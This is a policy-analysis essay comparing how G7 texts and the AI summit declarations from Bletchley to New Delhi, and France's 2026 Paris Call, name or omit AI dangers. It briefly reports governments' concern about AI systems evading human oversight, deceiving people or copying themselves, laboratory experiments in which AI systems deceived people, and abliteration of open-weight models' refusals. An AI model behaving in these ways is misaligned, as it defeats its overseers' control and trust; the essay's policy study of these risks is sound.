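The G7 returned to the subject of weapons under the French presidency. On 29 May 2026 its digital ministers, meeting in Paris, recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They put this in a section called "Promoting Secure AI", before one on adoption and growth. The section covers misuse and mentions design flaws, but not models that copy themselves or escape control. The ministers promised a "pro-innovation approach" and talks on making countries' risk assessments easier to compare. The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), a web page that introduces the ministers' text, lists the section as "AI safety", a term the ministers had not used for it.

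American reservations weakened the declaration's passage on sustainable data centres, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. The copy published at the University of Toronto has two stray closing brackets in sentences about energy, perhaps left over from a negotiating draft.

Nineteen days later, at Evian, the leaders issued nine statements, none of them devoted to AI. Frontier models appear in a single paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), under "Global economy", after the International Monetary Fund and before quantum technology. Finance ministers and central bank governors are to involve financial supervisors, banks and technology companies in their talks on the subject, and to consider productivity and jobs. The leaders also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share information and good practice "in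 light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". That group consists of officials from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. Cyber risk thus returned to a leaders' text, chiefly as a threat to the financial system.

Macron's press conference was broader than the statement he had helped negotiate, evidently because the host could raise his own priorities more easily there. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he argued for better regulation of frontier models to keep them from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity or society. He announced that a group of democracies would work out common standards, with a ministerial meeting in September.

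### "Trusted partners"

The "recent developments" included the US order of 12 June against Anthropic. The order barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which forced Anthropic to cut off every customer. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reported that Anthropic had launched both models only on 9 June.

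The order was an export control issued through the Commerce Department, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may explain why the order covered foreign users in the United States.

The government's security worry was plausible. Mythos is good at finding flaws in computer code, and cybersecurity experts feared it would speed up attacks on banks, according to the Reuters report *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* in The Jerusalem Post. But defenders need the same ability. Before the order, Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The Hiroshima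 Code had already noted in 2023 that offensive cyber capabilities could also be useful for defence.

The order was also a trade problem for the other G7 governments, because their companies had lost a product overnight through a decision in which they had no say. In ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said that countries could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Rival suppliers saw an opening, and the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, went to Evian to look for partners in every G7 country.

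Several delegations raised the matter at the opening dinner on 15 June, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. They discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners" could use advanced American models despite the restrictions. One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies. Lutnick was a natural person to ask because his department both promotes American exports and administers export controls.

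Such a scheme would address both concerns. American security officials could decide whom to trust with the models, while allied governments would regain access to a market and could strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. The allies' access would still depend on Washington, however. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made both arguments when she said that the two sides' financial systems were connected and that people and businesses should be able to use the best models safely.

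The leaders left the idea out of their growth statement. Bitter writes that reports soon followed of an American-led coalition based on the "trusted partner" programme, and that Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks. The US government restored the two models on 1 July. The Evian statement places frontier AI among the concerns of finance ministers, although the most contentious AI question at the summit was who could use an American product.

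### What the sequence can show

The G7 leaders' own passages on AI were general from the start. From Hiroshima to Evian, the leaders never listed biological weapons or self-copying models among the dangers of AI in these passages, though their October 2023 statement welcomed a code that did. Comparing the Code directly with later communiqués therefore exaggerates the retreat from catastrophic risk. The wording changed more clearly in documents below leaders' level, which omitted weapons in September 2023, included them that October, omitted them again in Montréal in 2025 and restored them in Paris in 2026.

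The seven national leaders at Apulia were the same people who had met at Hiroshima, so a change of government cannot explain why the Apulia communiqué left out the dangers named in the Code. Italy's interest in jobs might explain it, as might the ordinary difference between a communiqué and a technical code.

The comparison is much weaker for Kananaskis. By then five of the seven national leaders had been replaced, including the American president, and the host and the format had changed. Canadian priorities, American objections or the shorter statements could each explain why "safe" was dropped. The new formula lasted into the French presidency, so it was more than a Canadian preference. It may have lasted because of continuing American influence, or only because of the habit of copying language that everyone has already accepted.

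The most useful comparison is between the Paris declaration of 29 May and the Evian statement of 17 June. Digital ministers named weapons as a risk in Paris, but the leaders' growth statement left them out, although the presidency was the same and the technology had barely changed. The most likely reason is that finance officials work on texts about economic growth, which would support the idea that a forum's purpose affects the risks it names, even within one organisation. But the order against Anthropic came between the two meetings, and the leaders may have thought that their ministers had already dealt with weapons. The foreign ministers' declaration of November 2026, under the same presidency, allows a further comparison.

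American representatives accepted the Paris wording, so the Trump administration was evidently willing to mention chemical and biological misuse, at least under the heading of security. Its arrival in 2025 therefore cannot by itself explain every omission. When the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, Canada, France and the United States will have hosted in turn under the same American president, which will make it easier to separate the host's influence from the American government's.

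## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Each host reshapes the AI summit, so the four declarations differ from one another more than the G7's texts do. Comparing them is easier because many of the same governments endorsed them, accepting very different descriptions of AI's dangers within little more than two years.

### Bletchley: "serious, even catastrophic, harm"

The governments at Bletchley Park divided AI's dangers into two parts in the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). One paragraph covers AI already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and mentions fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. The next covers the "frontier", a term they extended to some narrower systems that could cause harm.

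The Bletchley Declaration named two sources of danger from frontier AI, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what people actually want. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI's power to amplify disinformation. Later commentators most often quote the declaration's warning that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

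Twenty-eight countries and the EU accepted this description of the risks, including the United States and China, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. A large and varied group was therefore able to agree on more than vague language about disputed risks. The declaration was more cautious about what anyone would do. The governments resolved to act on frontier risks "as appropriate", and allowed their policies to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to disclose their plans. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

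A smaller group went further on the second day. The chair's statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) concerns cooperation between governments and the companies that develop AI in their countries. Ten countries and the EU supported it, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other firms. China is not on the list. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes the Bletchley signatories as dominated by the Global North, meaning the richer countries. That is true of the testing statement but less true of the declaration, which Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda also joined.

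Four developers agreed at the summit to let officials test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Seoul: more precise dangers, without China

The next summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired in May 2024, produced two main government texts. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley, agreed on the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

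In the 2024 Seoul Declaration, leaders referred to a "broad range of risks" from AI without naming a particular danger, and called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They supported the G7's Hiroshima code and the new safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They also aimed to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that China would have found hard to accept.

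The ministers in Seoul dropped the word "catastrophic" and wrote of "severe risks" instead, but they described the dangers much more precisely than the Bletchley declaration had. They warned that a model might meaningfully help "non-state actors" to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and that a system might "evade human oversight" by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. Engineers can test for these behaviours, whereas the Bletchley declaration had mentioned loss of control only as a general problem of "control".

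The ministers' list also omits cyberattacks, which had been a special concern at Bletchley. It covers weapons held by terrorists and criminals but not by states. The ministers' sentence about their own role in managing risk mentions only "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, so it leaves out any model that a company keeps for its own researchers, however capable.

The ministers' main plan was to set thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk at which a model would be severely dangerous without precautions. They intended to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify these levels, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the plan more firmly. In it, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries would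 "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", although the ministers had promised only proposals.

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 25 signed the Seoul ministerial statement, as did Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign. Chinese representatives attended the Seoul meeting in person and, by the UK government's account, took part in the discussions on safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, records that China did not sign at Seoul but signed the following year in Paris. China may have found the ministers' plans for outside evaluation of models and shared testing among safety institutes hard to accept, though that is a guess. Alarming language was evidently not the obstacle, since China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley six months before Seoul.

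At Seoul, ten close partners produced the general text, and a more varied group of 27 countries produced the specific one. This doesn't fit the idea that texts get vaguer as more governments take part. Similarly, G7 leaders write in general terms, and ministers or officials list the dangers. The level of the meeting and the expertise of the people who draft for it may matter more than the size of the group.

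### What the companies promised at Seoul

The two host governments also announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by AI companies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI.

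Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions, how the company would keep its models below them, and what it would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no precaution could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies chose their own thresholds, with advice from governments where appropriate, and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

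Four more firms had joined by the time of the Paris summit or later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published none, namely 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework concerned AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese ones.

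More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Their contents vary a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic's threshold for weapons was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and deploy them. Cohere's framework concentrated on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are closer to present harms than to the severe risks in the pledge.

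*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Phrases such as "may consider" left many important decisions open, including whether to pause development, and the researchers judged measures against loss of control especially thin. Some companies had also weakened earlier promises without a clear explanation, although the Seoul text required one.

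These standards are demanding for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would still have scored only 54 per cent. Even so, the frameworks had some practical effect. Bengio and colleagues describe them as "if-then commitments", under which a developer responds in a set way when a model reaches a defined level. They report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed.

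Lawmakers have since made part of the pledge compulsory. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories commit to defining measurable levels of risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that include thresholds for "catastrophic risk"; the summit texts had by then dropped the word "catastrophic". Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, although it is not yet clear what would count as a breach. The California law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the ministers in Seoul had left out.

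### Paris: one named risk

Governments had planned to consider proposals for thresholds at the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, which France and India co-chaired. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains none and does not mention the plan.

The 2025 Paris statement covers the earlier summits in one paragraph. It "commend[s]" Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note[s]" the companies' voluntary commitments, the same verb the leaders in Seoul had used for them. In diplomatic usage, "note" means to acknowledge something without necessarily approving it. The only danger the statement describes as a risk is the one to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

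Present harms and economic worries get more space. The signatories wanted to avoid market concentration, reduce digital divides and limit AI's demand for energy. They announced a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and a platform to support public-interest AI. The platform's nine founders included Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The signatories also called the summit the first to discuss AI and energy, although the ministers in Seoul had already encouraged low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres.

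The first-day list of signatories has 57 countries, with Estonia entered twice, as well as seven international bodies and eight private or academic organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The United States objected on grounds of innovation and the United Kingdom on grounds of security. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had been at Bletchley but were not on the list either. The other 22 Bletchley countries had acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm in 2023 and now accepted a statement that did not mention it.

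The Council of the EU (2025) circulated a copy on 7 February that has the same paragraph on safety, word for word, so a last-minute compromise in the conference hall was not the reason they did so. A leaked draft gives some evidence about any earlier bargaining.

### The limit to civil uses

A footnote to the title of the Paris statement limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only" and describes this as the approach of previous summits. The statement therefore contains no promises about military AI, such as systems that choose targets or fly drones. The footnote was already in the copy of 7 February.

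The texts of previous summits only partly support the claim about them. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul documents contain such a limit, although the Seoul ministers' phrase "commercially or publicly available" comes close. That phrase depends on who can obtain a model, while the Paris note depends on what people use it for. If an army used an ordinary commercial chatbot to plan attacks, the chatbot would fit the Seoul phrase, but that use would lie outside the Paris statement. A secret model that a company uses in its own commercial research would fall within the Paris statement but would not fit the Seoul phrase.

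Governments may have good reasons to keep military AI out of these declarations. Countries with rival armed forces, such as China, France and India, can sign a statement on AI more easily if it does not cover their military programmes. The UN General Assembly also limited its scientific panel on AI to non-military matters, and some governments discuss military AI in separate declarations.

The footnote does not account for the statement's omission of biological weapons. The ministers in Seoul were concerned about terrorists getting help from a commercial model, and preventing that depends on how companies build and sell a civilian product. Loss of control over a commercial system is equally a civil problem. The drafters could have kept both dangers without changing the footnote. They even left in a reference to "humanitarian law", which governs armed conflict and has little bearing on civil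 uses.

### New Delhi: "potential security aspects"

India's summit a year later had three themes (People, Planet and Progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars. The declaration follows the pillars, which cover access to AI resources, economic growth, trustworthy systems, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. The final text, in the copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It also does not mention human rights, which the declarations from all the earlier summits did.

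The closest it comes is a paragraph headed "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the participants recognised the importance of security in AI systems and observed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They did not specify what these were aspects of. The mention of "security in AI systems" and of technical solutions suggests protection against hacking and tampering, but a government worried about biological weapons could read "potential security aspects" as including that concern.

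At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they used almost the same construction, but replaced the risks with "security aspects" and described understanding them as important rather than urgent. In response, they turned to "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text, which is only a few pages long, mostly describing charters, guides and platforms that the participants "take note of".

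The Indian government also announced a set of pledges by AI companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls them "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates their focus on safety. In the first, companies agreed to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems, to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns testing AI in different languages and cultures. Multilingual testing can help with safety, because safeguards may work less well outside English, but neither pledge mentions thresholds or withholding a dangerous model. The usage data is due by the next summit, and The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* expects companies to report their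 progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework.

The ministry lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, as well as 26 of the 28 countries from Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. New members with other priorities cannot fully explain the change in language, since nearly all the old members accepted it.

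The evidence of danger had not declined since Bletchley. Bengio and colleagues published their 2026 report in the same month as the New Delhi summit. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that Bengio presented the report there and that several sessions dealt with testing. Ministers who endorsed the declaration could therefore have heard about the risks it left out. If scientific evidence drove the wording of these declarations, New Delhi's should have been stronger than Bletchley's.

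India's priorities fit the change better. It was the first developing country to host a summit in the series and had planned well in advance to focus on inclusion, as MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* describes. But India had no fixed objection to the language of risk, since it had accepted "catastrophic" at Bletchley and "severe risks" in Seoul when it was a guest.

### The draft of 10 February 2026

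The EU's approval procedure began in mid-January with the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). A draft of the declaration marked "revised", the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), went to national officials nine days before the date on the declaration. Its paragraph on security is the same as in the final text, and the rest is almost identical. The final text has "centred" for "centered", "complementarity" for "complimentarily", "work to foster" for "work to fostering", and an added comma. The draft also leaves the number of countries blank and has "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsers. The Council sent delegations the same wording again on 13 February, for the European Commission to endorse on the EU's behalf.

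Governments had thus settled the substance before anyone arrived in New Delhi. The Indian government still released the declaration a day late, to gather more signatures rather than to negotiate the wording. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters on the Friday that it had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. "We are just trying to maximize the number", he said.

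The draft doesn't show who kept risk out of the text. "Revised" implies at least one earlier version, which may have had stronger language. India may have left risks out from the beginning, or removed them in January when another government complained. Either way, the drafters probably anticipated who would sign and chose words that the United States, China and Russia could all accept.

### The four texts compared

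The Seoul column combines the leaders' and ministers' texts. The named dangers in it come from the ministers.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Deliberate misuse, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Not named | Not named |
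| Loss of control | "Issues of control" and alignment | Evading oversight, deception, self-copying without approval | Not named | Not named |
| Present harms | Bias, privacy, unfairness, deceptive content | Privacy, environmental footprint | Information integrity, effects on jobs, energy use | Energy use, and a need for new skills |
| Growth and access | A pro-innovation approach, and help for developing countries | Innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety | Most of the text | Nearly all of the text |
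| Duties of developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety, with testing | Responsibility reaffirmed, with a separate company pledge | Earlier pledges noted | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Follow-up | A meeting in 2024 and a research network | Proposals for thresholds before Paris, and cooperation among safety institutes | Observatories on jobs and energy, and support for the new UN bodies | Voluntary platforms, guides and playbooks |

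The governments at Bletchley already wanted to bridge the digital divide and avoid excessive regulation. Over the four summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, growth and access took up more of the agenda, while the material on frontier risk became more exact and then disappeared. The sharpest change came between Seoul and Paris.

### The dispute over New Delhi

Supporters of the New Delhi text point first to its breadth. Indian state radio, News On AIR, described "a broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) concedes that an agreement among so many parties was bound to be "broad and generic". It still finds the agreement significant because a few laboratories, mostly American, have become so powerful that other countries need some say in what happens.

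The change of subject also has defenders. For many governments, the more pressing danger is that their people will get no benefit from AI at all. Brookings sees the new emphasis as a reflection of that fear, which is heightened by regulatory barriers and by systems designed for other countries. Research ICT Africa considers the Indian agenda "certainly more public-interest facing" than the earlier ones. According to the German broadcaster DW, speakers at the New Delhi summit repeatedly argued that leadership in AI should be judged by the practical difference it makes, not by the power of a country's models.

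Critics answer that the declaration secured almost nothing. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). She took the American signature as proof that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The institute had already complained about the whole summit series in *Reframing Impact*, saying that the original idea of a safety summit had "diluted over time".

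In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Anda Bologa says she thinks the breadth is deliberate. Countries as different as the United States, China and Russia could sign because the text sets no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Bologa finds this a low bar when companies are adopting AI so quickly.

Human rights groups had another objection. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty International wanted commitments against predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, and found none. India's Internet Freedom Foundation wrote that the summit "promises little more than spectacle". These groups were concerned with present harms, so a return to the Bletchley agenda of weapons and runaway systems would not have satisfied them.

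Kak's argument from the American signature is weaker than it seems. Washington had refused a text in Paris that gave more space to international governance, but Cuba and Iran also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and they have no reason to please American companies. A text that imposes no obligations can be acceptable to the industry without having been written for it. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement of the same document as a step towards stronger global governance. The fact that both could sign suggests that the text commits them to little.

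The earlier summits were less strict than the critics sometimes make them look. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts required any government to test a model or punish a company. They did create expectations that outsiders could check, such as a deadline for company frameworks, and outsiders later found that eight signatories had missed it. New Delhi's usage statistics will also allow outside checks, but on a different subject. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical than Kak. He told the AFP news agency that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and urged governments to turn them into binding law.

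The Seoul summit is harder for supporters to explain. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed its 2024 ministerial statement, which has one section on equitable access and capacity-building and another on biological weapons and systems that escape human oversight. Their interest in development did not require leaving out severe risks. The 2026 declaration may have had to omit them to win over particular governments or to satisfy the host.

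## Case study: France's two texts, February 2025 and November 2026

In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, where governments signed a statement with almost nothing about catastrophic risk. On 9 November 2026 he held a smaller meeting at the Élysée Palace, where participants signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers. Comparing the two texts can help test whether a host's settled priorities decide which dangers a text includes, though the guests, the purpose of the meeting and the technology had also changed.

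### The draft of 30 January 2025

French officials had nearly finished the 2025 statement well before the summit opened. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, includes a complete draft dated 30 January, which several people had passed to the editors.

Governments signed nearly the same document twelve days later. It has the same six priorities in the same order: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. It keeps the plans for a public-interest platform and for observatories on energy and jobs, and the paragraph on safety is word for word the same. The final version fills in the number of countries, which the draft gives as "XX". It also has footnotes, including one that limits the statement to civil uses of AI, while Transformer's copy of the draft has none. Either the drafters added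 the limit in the first week of February, or the newsletter left the notes out when it reproduced the text.

The word "risks" occurs once in the draft, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity. "Safe" appears only in lists of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and two of the four mentions of "safety" concern the earlier summits. Transformer correctly expected few revisions. The French government did not reply to its request for comment.

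The draft is dated 30 January, which rules out some explanations. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, had come out the day before. Anyone who wanted to add biological weapons or loss of control to the text had an official source to cite and more than a week to make the change. Donald Trump had returned to the American presidency on 20 January, so the drafters also knew which administration they would be dealing with.

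### The envoy, the vice president and the British refusal

According to the newsletter Transformer, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, had called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Transformer attributes the omission to her, which is a plausible inference, but the newsletter had no account of who wrote which sentence. Her opinion was not a long-standing French position, since France had signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, which both took such risks seriously.

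Whether her remark was reasonable depends on what counts as evidence. Transformer pointed to the growing number of experiments in which AI systems had deceived people or pursued unintended aims. These were laboratory results, and a sceptical official could answer that researchers had set up the situations to provoke bad behaviour, but that answer became much harder to give after the summer of 2026.

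JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on the summit's second day. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He asked for rules that would help the industry grow, criticised European regulation of data and online platforms, and suggested that large companies might want safety rules as protection from competitors. The threats he described came from authoritarian governments, which he said had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. He warned that countries that bought their subsidised technology would regret it. His speech combined an economic agenda with a national security one, and said little about terrorists with biological weapons or AI systems that escape control.

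The speech cannot have shaped the wording of the statement, which had been written twelve days earlier, though commentators often treat it as the moment when the summits turned away from safety. The drafters may have anticipated the speech, since Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office and few people expected his government to welcome new rules.

Still, the French seem more likely to have cut the passage on risk because the subject did not interest them than to please Washington. Transformer noted that the draft's emphasis on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" would make an American signature unlikely, but the drafters kept those words. If they had cut that passage as a concession, they would presumably have cut these words too. The United States did not sign, and gave little explanation beyond the vice president's speech.

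A British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or sufficiently address harder questions about national security and the challenge AI poses to it. When reporters asked whether Britain was following the American lead, Downing Street replied that it was not aware of the American reasons for not signing. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it had no general objection to joining French initiatives.

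Safety campaigners criticised the statement for different reasons. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that it was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and ignored the security risks of superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. An unnamed specialist in AI governance wanted governments to say that they would prepare for companies to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) within a few years. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, complained that the statement contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Bradley also predicted that the Trump administration would not see signing as in its interest, and advised Britain to consider refusing too.

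The statement had some defenders. Nick Moës, executive director of The Future Society, a policy institute, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", though he too wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

British officials and the campaigners therefore both thought something was missing, but asked for different things. The campaigners wanted governments to restrain the companies that build frontier models. The British spokesperson's complaint was about national security and how international governance would work in practice. Thresholds for severe risk, the main task left unfinished after Seoul, would have partly met both complaints, but the spokesperson did not mention them, although Britain had co-chaired the meeting that promised them.

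### The Paris Call

The 2026 document opens with language that would have suited the 2025 summit. Its signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and they describe responsible development and adoption as "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress". They say they aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". The word "adoption" occurs four times in a short text, and the signatories justify several of their safety measures by their benefits to business. They say independent evaluation should build the trust that enables wider use, and clear liability rules should give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

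The signatories name the dangers in the first of three commitments, a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They promise to focus particularly on dangerous misuse, including in the cyber domain and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They add "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Nuclear weapons and, more importantly, loss of control were not on the list that the G7's digital ministers drew up in Paris in May. The word "catastrophic" does not appear, and the closest phrases are "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks".

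Under the same commitment, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so that others can compare them. They also plan a public repository, which might hold benchmarks, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

All signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and credible outside evaluation. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and which risks they know of. They also promise to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". Ministers in Seoul had addressed only models on sale or open to the public, not those in training or internal use.

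One provision concerns abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Anyone can try this on an open-weight model, which the public can download. Signatories such as Hugging Face and Mistral AI depend on open models, and the wording reflects their interest. Developers "acknowledge" the risk and the importance of dealing with it while keeping the benefits of open release, but they do not say what they will do about it.

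The signatories also promise to share information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, and to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.

The preamble's list of earlier work shows how the French now wished to place the document. It includes the G7's Hiroshima Process, the company pledges from Seoul, the talks on AI at Evian, a Security Council meeting of 23 September and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which more than twenty leaders had issued two days earlier. It omits Macron's own summit of February 2025 and the New Delhi summit.

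| | Statement of February 2025 | Paris Call of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Summit co-chaired with India | About 50 invited participants, on AI and security |
| Signatories | Nearly 60 countries, with international and private bodies | 6 governments at first, then 9, with companies and civil society groups |
| Economic aims | Access, innovation, jobs, competition | "Safe adoption" and progress |
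| Misuse | Not named | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Loss of control | Not named | Named, with autonomy and misalignment |
| Present harms | Information integrity, effects on jobs, energy use | Not named |
| Duties of developers | Earlier voluntary pledges noted | Disclosure, support for outside evaluation, means of shutdown |

The only problems the 2025 statement discussed at any length were present harms: jobs, disinformation and energy use. The Paris Call includes none of them.

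### Signatures and the word "verification"

Six governments signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and four other organisations beside them. The four are Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero, the groups SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, and the French foreign policy institute Ifri. According to the page, the statement remains open to new endorsements.

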